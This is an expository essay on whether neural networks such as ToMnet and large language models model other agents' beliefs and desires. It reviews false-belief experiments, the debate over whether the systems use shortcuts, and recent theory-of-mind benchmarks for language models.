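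Whether ToMnet has any desires at all is a harder question. The crudest version of the action theory of desire implies that it wants to predict accurately. But the training program, not ToMnet, calculates the loss and changes the weights. After training stops, ToMnet continues to produce predictions, and nothing in it registers whether they were right. In the first experiment, a formula with one parameter also predicted ToMnet's outputs closely, so ascribing a desire for accuracy to it would not help predict them. These are good reasons to doubt that ToMnet has desires, but they depend on how it works and how little it does, so they would not apply to every system that models agents.

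It is also debatable whether ToMnet modelled desires at all. In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger points out that researchers disagree about whether a reward function corresponds to a goal, a desire or an intention in human psychology. He adds that assigning a number to each outcome misses much of the structure of what people want. Someone may enjoy coffee only after eating, or like coffee and sugar together but neither alone, and an observer who knows this can predict what they will order in a café they have never visited.

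The targets' preferences in ToMnet's grids had no such structure. An observer could predict each agent in the second experiment from a rule, such as that it takes a short route to the pink object or that it goes to whatever is nearest. The agents also saw the whole grid and were never mistaken about where anything was, so the observer did not need to distinguish where the pink object was from where the agent took it to be. Rabinowitz and colleagues addressed this in two further experiments, in which objects could move out of an agent's sight.

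### Limits and later versions

Rabinowitz and colleagues called their experiments simple and listed their limitations. They had worked only in grids. ToMnet always had full information, although observers in real life often don't. It also only observed other agents, whereas people use their understanding of others to decide what to do.

Jara-Ettinger also raised the amount of data ToMnet used as a problem. It trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in all, to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning in the same way would need about 175,000 labelled examples a day. The comparison is rough, because the researchers did not tune their settings and may have used more examples than they needed. But it still counts against ToMnet as an account of how children learn to understand others.

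A network that needs so many examples might also have learned something that holds only for those examples. *AGENT* (2021), a set of tests inspired by studies of infants, partly supports this worry. An extended version of ToMnet did reasonably well when the test scenes resembled the ones it had trained on, but much worse when the physical layout changed or the scene called for different but related reasoning.

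*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) changed how ToMnet uses past behaviour to make predictions. In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are fixed. In the new version, another network uses the embedding to set some of those weights, so part of the "general theory" held in them becomes specific to each agent. The agents had to find a key and a door of their favourite colour. For agents that searched by testing guesses, the new version correctly identified 82% of the time whether they were looking for something, going to it or picking it up, compared with 76% for ToMnet. When the agents appeared in training one type at a time, as they might in life, the figures were 55% and 47%. The improvement in predicting single moves was much smaller.

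Nguyen and colleagues also hid from the observer some obstacles that the agents could see. ToMnet's accuracy in predicting the same agents' next move fell from 60% to 54%, and the new version's fell by about as much. An observer with less information than its target can still make useful predictions.

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts a version of ToMnet inside an agent that plays a cooking game, in which two players make and serve onion soup. Each player has a profile, a list of weights for how much it values things such as cooking or serving. The ToMnet observes the game from one player's limited point of view and predicts the partner's next action and what the partner values. A second network then plans that player's moves, using the player's own profile and ToMnet's embeddings of the partner.

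With four recordings of earlier games with the same type of partner, this player's team served about 1.2 soups a game. The team served about 0.7 when the player planned using only its own profile, while pairs of networks that had trained together served 2.1. When the player had no recordings and had to learn about its partner during the game, modelling the partner brought no measurable benefit. The player has something like preferences of its own, and it models its partner's preferences without adopting them.

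Other researchers have tried to separate beliefs from desires, which ToMnet's embeddings can mix together. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people walking around a real university campus, represented as a map of 3,185 points. Their network, which has three layers named after belief, desire and intention, predicted the walkers' destinations far better than ToMnet did. On the Brier score, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 2 is a confident wrong one, ToMnet scored 0.86 after a quarter of the route and 0.72 near the end, while the new network scored about 0.10 throughout. It is odd that seeing more of the route made so little difference to a system that infers destinations from how people walk. The researchers acknowledge that nothing ties the three layers to actual mental states. The belief layer could hardly have tracked beliefs anyway, because the simulated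 walkers differed in their preferences, not their beliefs.

Doering and colleagues dealt with this in a later network, the one tested against a hand-written Bayesian observer at predicting pedestrians, by supplying each simulated pedestrian's actual beliefs and preferences as the right answers during training. The beliefs were about which places were open and which were closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only the estimated beliefs, the estimated preferences and the current route, so researchers can change one estimate, hold the others fixed and see how the prediction changes.

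They first replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of someone who wanted something else, such as food instead of a lecture. Halfway along the route, this raised the predicted probability of the matching destinations by 15 percentage points on average, and by 34 when they used an artificial profile that valued nothing else. Changing beliefs had much less effect. When they edited the network's estimate so that the pedestrian believed the actual destination was closed, that destination's probability fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for pedestrians the network had not trained on. In this simulation nobody sets out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had fully learned how beliefs affect behaviour would have reduced the probability to almost zero. A version without an estimate of beliefs predicted destinations about as well. False beliefs were rare in the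 training data, with at most five of the 24 places wrongly believed closed, so the network could predict most journeys without considering them.

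## ToMnet's false-belief tests and what they show

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether ToMnet could predict the behavior of an agent that was wrong about its surroundings. In their tests, objects moved while the agent could not see them. They concluded that ToMnet had learned to treat agents as acting on their own beliefs about the world. The results also fit a simpler explanation, and no one has yet run an experiment that would distinguish between the two.

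### A Sally-Anne test on a grid

The target agents were again neural networks with sight and memory, which had to reach a subgoal before their preferred object. Each agent saw only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it. When it stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would swap places. If the swap happened entirely outside the agent's view, the agent received the same input as it would have without the swap and took the same next step.

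An agent sees its favourite blue object, walks to the subgoal, and heads back after a swap it didn't see. It is then in much the same position as Sally. The parallel isn't exact, because the agents had encountered swaps in training and had learned to search again when an object was missing. An ideal agent would be at least 90% sure that the object was still in its old place, but not certain.

ToMnet trained on 40 of these agents and then predicted the behavior of 40 others, given recordings of four past episodes for each. It received the whole grid, including every swap, but nothing in its input marked which squares the agent could see.

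ToMnet had no output for beliefs, so the researchers did what others had done with apes and infants and looked at what it expected the agent to do. They built scenes in which an agent saw the blue object and then had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. They compared the agent's probability of turning back with and without a swap:

reduction = (P(back | no swap) − P(back | swap)) ÷ P(back | no swap)

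A swap that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, reduces it by 75%. The researchers moved the subgoal further from the object by lengthening the walk. A swap made the agents much less likely to turn back when the object's old place was within two squares of the subgoal, but made no difference when it was further away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, even though its input showed that the object had gone.

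Scenes built by hand might be unusual, so the researchers also let agents move freely through random mazes until they reached the subgoal. They kept the episodes in which an agent had seen its preferred object on the way, and compared what it would do next with and without a swap. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, P and Q:

divergence = H(average of P and Q) − average of H(P) and H(Q)

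H is the uncertainty, in bits, of a set of probabilities, calculated as the sum of p × log₂(1/p). The divergence is 0 when the swap changes nothing and 1 when the two sets have no action in common. For an agent that turns left with probability 0.9 without a swap and 0.1 with one, and otherwise turns right, the divergence is about 0.53.

For the real agents, the divergence fell to zero once the swap was out of view. ToMnet's predictions also changed much more after nearby swaps than after distant ones, but with no sharp cut-off at two squares. ToMnet assigned some probability to an agent responding to a change it could not have seen.

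ToMnet also forecast which squares an agent would visit later in the episode. It correctly predicted that even a swap the agent did not see would eventually change the agent's path, since an agent that returns to the object's old place finds it missing and goes elsewhere.

The researchers then trained ToMnet on a mixed population, in which some agents could see only the squares next to them and others up to four squares away. The input didn't label the agents by type, so ToMnet had to infer each agent's range of sight from its past episodes. It predicted that short-sighted agents would miss more swaps and so act on outdated information more often.

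### Predicting what an agent would report

An agent's next move does not always show what it has seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues noticed that agents with wider views were often slow to respond to swaps. In one case, an agent's preferred blue object suddenly appeared directly above it, but the agent became only slightly more likely to move up. It usually turned back for the object on the following step. An observer that judged only by the first move would conclude that the agent had not seen the object.

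The researchers therefore gave the agents an extra output that reports where each object is. It assigns a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the object being absent. The researchers trained this output on the objects' true positions. It draws on the same memory as the agent's moves but does not influence them, so removing it from a trained agent would not change the agent's behaviour.

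ToMnet received a matching output and was trained to predict the agents' reports. It then had to predict new agents' reports from their movements alone. It predicted that an agent's report would change only if the swap happened in view, again with a soft boundary. It also predicted that agents with narrower views would report more false beliefs. Its character embeddings separated blind agents and those that saw one square in each direction from the rest, but hardly distinguished agents that saw three squares from those that saw four, because their past behaviour was too similar.

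These predictions show that an agent's movements, together with the layout of the grid, contain enough information to reconstruct much of what it would report. They don't show that ToMnet had learned to do this before it was trained on the reports. The researchers acknowledge that real-life observers rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs, and suggest that people might learn partly from access to their own mental states. They also point out that no observer could learn to predict another's beliefs about each aspect of the world separately.

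Doering and colleagues argue that without such labels, nobody can distinguish a network that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioural correlate of them. But labels are not sufficient. Their own network was trained with them, and its estimates of what pedestrians believed were right for 76% of places, mostly because the pedestrians believed that most places were open. The network was much worse at identifying the few places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed. Its estimates improved when the simulation included more false beliefs.

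A further weakness is that ToMnet predicts an agent's report and its move as separate outputs, and the researchers did not test whether changing one would change the other. ToMnet could therefore predict both that an agent would report the object in its old place and that it would walk there, without using the predicted report to work out the move.

### A picture of the world or a rule about distance

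Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded from the swap tests that "representational Theory of Mind can arise simply by observing competent agents". They used "representational Theory of Mind" to mean an understanding that agents act on their own representations of the world, even mistaken ones. They considered ToMnet's design very straightforward and did not credit it for the result.

A rival explanation is that ToMnet learned the behaviour rule that changes far from an agent do not affect what it does next. In these grids an agent saw only the block around it, so what it could see depended only on distance. An observer that used only distance would therefore make the same predictions as one that represented what the agent had seen. Critics had raised the same objection to the experiments on chimpanzees, but those critics had to allow for whatever an animal might have learned over its lifetime,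 whereas the researchers here controlled everything ToMnet learned from.

In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) list simulated false-belief tests among the tasks that a network might solve by a shortcut, in this case by combining positions and distances. They note that nobody has shown that the networks took these shortcuts. More broadly, they argue that training rewards a network only for its score, so it puts no pressure on the network to think about minds, even in tasks that people solve that way.

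In *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, an open-source relative of ToMnet that they built. It predicts an agent's route one move at a time and has no mental-state net, the separate component for the target's momentary state. It still predicted agents accurately in a version of the Sally-Anne test, so a network can do this without that component. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute its success mainly to pattern recognition, helped by training data that included about 10% false-belief scenarios.

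That explanation does not work for the original ToMnet. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another copy on the same agents in grids where swaps never happened, and its predictions in the tests were much the same, which they found the most surprising of their results. This copy had never encountered a swap, so it cannot have memorised how agents respond to near or far ones.

ToMnet had, however, been trained on many agents that lacked information. Even without swaps, the agents had seen only part of each grid and could not be drawn to an object they had not come across. Because ToMnet received the whole grid, it would often predict their behavior wrongly unless it accounted for this. Training therefore favored learning which objects an agent had already passed, and the tests required ToMnet to extend this from agents that lacked information to agents whose information was out of date.

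ToMnet's design may have made that step easier than it sounds. The mental-state net receives the episode only up to the previous move, while the prediction net receives the current state of the grid directly. Immediately after a swap, the mental-state net has therefore processed only the old arrangement. If the prediction net has learned to rely on the current grid for squares near the agent and on the mental-state embedding for everything else, it will predict that the agent goes back to the object's old place, even if no agent in its training was ever mistaken.

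Nobody has checked whether ToMnet works this way. If it does, it would also have a record of where the agent had seen things, so "distant changes do not matter" describes it poorly. That record would do some of what a representation of belief does. But it would also be consistent with the rule that agents return to where they last saw something they like, and an observer can pass the original Sally-Anne test with such a rule too.

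### Weighing the evidence

Two findings are hard to explain by a single rule about distance. ToMnet predicted that unseen swaps would affect an agent later, but a rule that ignored distant changes would predict no effect. ToMnet also adjusted its predictions to how far each agent could see. A defender of the behaviour-rule reading can add that distant changes start to matter when the agent comes near, and that how near differs between agents. The rule then comes close to describing what an agent sees and when.

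The soft boundary slightly favours the simpler reading. In the mixed population, an observer might reasonably be unsure how far a particular agent could see. But in the main experiment every agent saw exactly two squares in each direction, in both training and tests, and ToMnet still did not learn a sharp limit. We would expect this from a network that had learned roughly how an object's influence declines with distance, although a network that represented what agents see could also get the limit slightly wrong.

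Some later work suggests that information about beliefs helps with prediction. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compared an observer network that learned to predict beliefs with one that did not. The first was better at predicting which target an agent would go for, and the advantage was greatest when the target was hidden from the agent. This makes it more plausible that a network trained to predict behaviour would come to represent beliefs. But if learning to predict behaviour alone produced equally good representations, the extra training on beliefs should not have helped so much.

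Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, consider the objection that an observer might predict behaviour well without inferring any mental states. They reply with the example of a driverless car passing children who are walking to school. The children may see an ice cream van across the road and run towards it, which a system that only extrapolated from their movements would not foresee. This is a good argument for modelling desires and perceptions in traffic, but we can learn little from it about ToMnet. ToMnet's grids contained only a handful of objects, and the agents had been through millions of similar mazes, so an observer could predict much of their behaviour from simple regularities.

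### Experiments that would separate the two readings

A better test would make distance and visibility come apart. The grid could have solid walls that agents cannot see through and long corridors that they can see along. ToMnet would first watch such agents in grids without swaps, so that it could learn how walls affect them but not how they respond to hidden changes. The two readings would then give different predictions:

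| Where the object moves | Rule about distance | Tracking what the agent has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the agent, behind a solid wall | The agent responds to the change | The agent goes to the old place |
| Far away, along an open corridor | The agent goes to the old place | The agent goes to the new place |

This resembles the experiment in which apes learned whether a barrier was see-through before watching a man stand behind it. In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda use another useful design, based on studies of chimpanzees competing for food. A player must choose the best of five boxes, two of which contain treats, while an opponent tries to take the larger treat. The opponent's view is sometimes blocked, so it may not know about a treat or may be wrong about where it is. Researchers can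 train the player only on games with no opponent or a fully informed one, then test it against opponents that are ignorant or mistaken.

They report that earlier networks scored above 95% on the kinds of game they had trained on but struggled with new kinds. ToMnet did better than those networks when it had never seen a swap. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because a player trained only against fully informed opponents has never encountered ignorance, whereas ToMnet had encountered it often.

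Even if ToMnet passed the test with walls, a sceptic could explain its success with a rule about unobstructed lines between an agent and an object, instead of the rule about distance. Chimpanzee researchers reached the same impasse, but we can look inside a network. Aru and colleagues urge researchers to focus mainly on this, by finding and manipulating the parts of a network that model other agents.

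Researchers could start by looking in ToMnet's mental-state embedding for the numbers that encode where an agent saw the blue object, then changing them to indicate a different square. If ToMnet represents the agent's belief, this edit should change several predictions together. ToMnet should predict that an agent that prefers blue will walk to the new square and report the object there. For an agent that prefers pink, the predicted report should change in the same way, but the predicted route should not change. If ToMnet instead relied on separate rules for moves and reports, there would be no reason to expect one edit to affect both correctly. The earlier shuffling of whole embeddings was too coarse to test this.

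Another useful test would include a target with no mind, such as a cart that drives to the location printed on an old map. Sahin and colleagues found that a language model handles false beliefs partly with machinery that also handles outdated photographs, but no one has made this kind of comparison with ToMnet. If ToMnet used the same numbers to represent an agent's mistaken memory and an outdated map, it would have learned something about outdated records in general, which would still be more than a rule about distance.

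### Does ToMnet believe anything?

After an unseen swap, ToMnet's input shows the blue object in its new place, but ToMnet predicts that the agent will go to the old one. This alone does not show that ToMnet distinguishes the two, since a network that failed to register distant swaps would make the same prediction. But its long-range forecasts did change when a swap happened out of view. ToMnet must therefore have registered the swap and kept it from affecting its prediction of the agent's next move. Whatever it represents about the agent, it does not share the agent's mistake, so it models without sharing in the narrow sense. (The measure records how much a forecast changes, not whether it shifts towards the object's new square, so we cannot tell how accurately ToMnet used the new location.)

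Whether ToMnet has beliefs of its own depends on what a belief is. Under interpretationism, it has them if ascribing them is the best way to predict what it will do. Saying that ToMnet believes the blue object has moved and believes that the agent doesn't know would add very little to what we can predict about its outputs by thinking about the agent. We can work out what the agent will probably do and assume that ToMnet's answer will be close to that, much as we can predict a barometer's reading from the weather.

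We need to consider ToMnet itself only when explaining its errors. When it predicts some chance that an agent will respond to a swap three squares away, we might say that it mistakenly believes the agent could have seen the swap. But we can explain the error equally well without mentioning beliefs, by saying that ToMnet's estimate of an object's influence falls off gradually with distance. ToMnet also does very little that would make a richer description useful. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that it answers only one type of question, what the agent will do next. It in fact also forecasts objects, squares and reports, but these all concern the same agent in the same grid. And if Dennett is right that we must ascribe beliefs and desires together, the lack of any good reason to ascribe desires to ToMnet also counts against its having beliefs. An interpretationist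 should therefore conclude that ToMnet probably has no beliefs.

The answer is less definite under representationalism about belief, the view that having a belief requires an inner representation that plays the right role. ToMnet has information about where the objects are, because the grid is part of its input, but this information amounts to a belief only if ToMnet uses it as a believer would. Many representationalists hold that a belief must combine with its owner's desires and guide the owner's actions. ToMnet takes no actions apart from making predictions, so by that requirement it has no beliefs about the grid.

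A less demanding version requires only that a system treat some of its representations as true and draw conclusions from them. ToMnet might meet this condition. To forecast where an agent will end up after finding its favourite object missing, it would have to treat the object's new location as where the object really is, and the old location only as where the agent saw it. Researchers could test this by changing ToMnet's internal record of where the object is now, without changing its record of where the agent saw it. The predicted next move should stay the same, but the forecast of where the agent eventually goes should shift to the altered location.

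## Testing language models for theory of mind, from 2023

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet to model agents, whereas language models mainly learn to continue text. Nevertheless, the first version of Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) reported that the best language models solved false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. Within weeks, small changes to the stories turned many of the right answers into wrong ones. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to design tests that models can't pass by using shortcuts.

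### The bag of popcorn

Some of Kosinski's stories resemble Sally's, with an object that is moved while someone is away. In others, a container has the wrong label. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, and it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about what she would see on opening the bag, the model completed it with "popcorn".

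*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken. In one altered story, a transparent plastic bag contains popcorn and no chocolate, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label.

Sam can see the popcorn, so the label should not fool her. Yet for what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. The result also depended on the wording. When the sentence was about Sam's delight at finding a bag of something she loves to eat, "popcorn" was more likely, at 58% to 36%, but an accidental extra space in the story reversed the order.

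GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when Sam could not read (98% for "chocolate"), when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When Ullman asked about Mark's belief, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although he had just taken it out.

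Ullman argues that a language model's failures on altered stories should count for more than its average score. Similarly, a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261 has probably memorised the small ones, so a mark of 99% would overstate its ability to multiply.

Some of these failures may not be about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often missed the inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that stating such inferences in the story removed many of the errors. Missed inferences of this kind may explain the errors about the transparent bag, but they can't explain the errors about Mark or about the label that Sam wrote herself.

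Kosinski responded by making the tests much harder to pass by accident. The final version has 40 tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new false-belief stories, because the classic ones were probably in the models' training data. Each task pairs a false-belief story with three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn task's controls, Sam looks into the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes him. Swapping "popcorn" and "chocolate" turns these four stories into eight, and each story has one question about the bag's contents and one about Sam's belief. A model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly.

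Under the strict marking, a model that always named the real contents would solve no tasks, even though it would get 14 of the 16 right without ever attributing a false belief. A model that copied the label whenever the story mentioned one would fail when Sam looks into the bag. A model that simply gave one food a higher probability than the other would fail on the swapped stories.

Under these rules, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The best models of the previous winter solved 20%, and older or smaller ones solved none. In a published reply, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for more controls, especially against associative learning, as in research on animals.

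### People fail too

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. People and models all scored at or near the maximum on false-belief stories, even newly written ones. When the stories were altered in ways like Ullman's, the GPT models again did badly, but 757 people also failed half of the alterations. If ordinary adults fail these stories too, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it cannot track beliefs than Ullman supposed.

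The researchers' test of social blunders gave GPT-4 a misleadingly low score and Llama 2 a misleadingly high one. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The models were asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 scored well below people on such questions, nearly always because it answered that the story did not say. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Llama 2 appeared to beat people, with a perfect score in all but one session. But the right answer was "no" in every story, and follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to call characters ignorant whatever the story said.

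### Searching for stories that fool a model

Ullman altered his stories by hand. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that looks for difficult stories automatically. It builds them from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. After each action, the program updates its record of what every character has seen and heard, so it can work out the right answers without a language model. Some stories include a secret witness, or a character too distracted by a phone to notice what happens.

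The program adds a few actions at a time, tests the model on the unfinished story, and gives priority to extending the versions that the model gets wrong. The finished stories are therefore fitted to the weaknesses of that particular model.

The researchers ran the search with 18 different sets of permitted actions and asked only what a single character believed or knew. Accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from 0% to 75% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The 9% is the worst of 18 results, on stories that the program chose because GPT-4o got them wrong, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4o would do on ordinary stories. But the errors show that GPT-4o had no method that works for every story of this kind. The models also had difficulty keeping track of where things were, so some of their errors had nothing to do with reasoning about minds.

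### How much the statistics of language explain

A model can also pass by favouring whichever place the text mentioned last. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 stories on which this strategy doesn't work. The stories come from a 2023 study by Trott and others, which wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object move, whether the final sentence has "thinks" or "looks for", which place the story names first, and which it names last. Every story names both places twice. A model that always chose the last place mentioned would get exactly half of the stories right, as would one that always chose the object's original place.

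For each story, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two places:

log odds = log (P(original place) ÷ P(new place))

Positive log odds are correct if the character missed the move and incorrect if she saw it. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 14 of them, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Having ten times as many weights was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points.

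The researchers also used the models to estimate how much of people's success could come from the statistics of language. If people relied only on which words tend to follow which, a good enough model's log odds should predict their answers, and knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction. It improved the prediction a great deal for all 41 models. People and most models also chose the original place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because we tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false. This effect was smaller, and its size in people was close to the middle of the models' range. So language statistics could account for people's response to the word "thinks", but not, at least in models of this size, for most of their sensitivity to what a character knows. The sample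 left out the strongest commercial models, which might account for more of that sensitivity.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same stories to copies of models saved at different points in training. Pythia models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance on theory of mind whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed to improve, and the two larger ones improved only late in training. The ability to report plain facts, such as where a shovel was at the end of the story, generally came earlier.

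Even then, the two larger models passed the false-belief stories only if the last sentence contained "thinks". With "looks for", they did worse than chance. When the character had seen the move and was right, "thinks" made the largest model more likely to choose the wrong place, and its accuracy on these stories dropped suddenly late in training. It seems to have learned in part that "thinks" signals a false belief. Further training on instructions and preferred answers made it markedly better at false-belief stories with "looks for". But it still made the kind of error Ullman had found with Mark. Its answers about the character who had moved the object changed depending on whether the other character had seen the move.

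### Beliefs about beliefs, and the models of 2026

Researchers often make the tests harder by nesting one belief inside another, as in "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such questions can be much easier than they look. If Sally stays in the room and she and Anne both watch the marble move to the box, that event determines both what Anne believes and what she thinks Sally believes, so a reader can answer just by saying where the marble is. If Sally leaves before the move, Anne's own belief depends on the move, but the belief she attributes to Sally depends on Sally having put the marble in the basket.

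You and colleagues therefore count the events. For a question with k layers, let s₁ be the latest event that settles the outermost belief, s₂ the latest that settles the first two layers together, and so on. The effective order of the question is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}| ≤ k

They applied this to Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark with up to four layers. Only 3 of its 120 four-layer questions needed four different events. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the place where the object really ended up. Only 6.6% of the two-layer location questions that Sclar and colleagues had released needed two events.

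In the new benchmark, HopToM, every layer needs its own event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models had to reply immediately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are from 2026.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
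| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Much of the difficulty comes from having to reply at once. With extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the same four models averaged 60.5% with four layers and 57.9% with five. The questions were also very hard for people, who got 33.3% right overall and about 9% with four or five layers in a small pilot, though unlike the models they could not look back at the story.

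Deeply nested questions remain hard for recent models, which get about two in five wrong even with time to reason. The slight rise in scores from four layers to five in some rows of the table may come from another shortcut. The deepest layer depends on one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that names an early location can be right by luck. Two open-weight models often followed too few layers. Of their wrong answers to four-layer questions, 75% for one model and 50% for the other were correct answers to a question with fewer layers, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is.

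A model can also be right about one belief in a story and wrong about another. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly state that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The benchmark therefore requires models to list every character's relevant beliefs and then classify each one, for instance as true or false and as private or shared. It covers 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs.

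The best model classified 85.95% of the labels correctly. Finding the beliefs was harder. The top F1 score, which is high only if a model lists most of the right beliefs and few wrong ones, was 61.63%. Models had particular trouble working out which facts in a story each character knew. But the reference answers came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose by comparing candidates with human annotations of 21 stories. A low score may therefore partly reflect disagreement with Claude about which beliefs matter.

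### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

In all of these tests, the model answers questions about other people. Riemer and colleagues objected in a 2025 position paper, *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*, that saying what a partner will do is different from acting on that prediction. A player of rock, paper, scissors might correctly say that her opponent always chooses rock and still fail to choose paper.

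*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction. It compared models with 251 people in a game where the player is an employee who works or shirks, and a computer opponent plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. The opponent adapts to what the player seems to expect, so the player has to keep anticipating it for 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points a round when asked only for its choice, and 27.8 when it first had to predict what the employer would do. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's average from 18.0 to 25.1 and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4.

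With the instruction, GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did about as well without it. In a separate game of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of differing sophistication and outperformed people.

A higher payoff does not prove that a player models its opponent better. DeepSeek and Gemini both earned more when asked to predict the employer, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than a coin toss and Gemini's were worse. The instruction may have helped partly by breaking up repetitive play, since players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, which fits the explanation that the older models could already predict the employer but did not use this ability until asked.

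*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap more directly by reversing the Sally-Anne test. A model had to give Sally a certain belief, rather than say what she believed. It could not talk to her, only move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that each saw only what she needed to see. Some of the 600 tasks also involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs. For each task, the researchers wrote matching ordinary questions about a story in which the same beliefs arose.

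Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at answering questions than at acting. Its odds of succeeding at a false-belief task were about an eighth of its odds of answering the matching questions correctly. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question sets would succeed at about 53% of the tasks. GPT-5 showed no clear gap between the two. It succeeded at about 80% of all action tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more than theirs with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base. The comparison with people is only approximate, because they had to pass two easy tasks to take part and used a click-and-drag display instead of text.

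The objection therefore holds for some models but not others. It is still a good reason to test action separately, because nobody could have told from the question sets alone which models would have the gap.

### What passing a test shows

If a model passes with all these controls, its answers must depend on what the character has seen and heard, not just on a label, the last place mentioned or an assumption that everyone is wrong. A sceptic can still propose a behaviour rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them, but would need further rules for labels, phone calls and secret witnesses. As with the apes, the more varied the tests, the less plausible such a collection of rules becomes. However, the model's method may not be specific to minds, since Sahin and colleagues found that some components that handle false beliefs also handle copied variables in Python code.

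Kosinski's paired questions also show that, in these stories, GPT-4 could model beliefs "without having them" in the narrow sense. It answered that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam will tell a friend it is full of chocolate. It attributed to Sam a belief that contradicted its own answer about the bag, as a child does when she points to the box and predicts that Sally will look in the basket.

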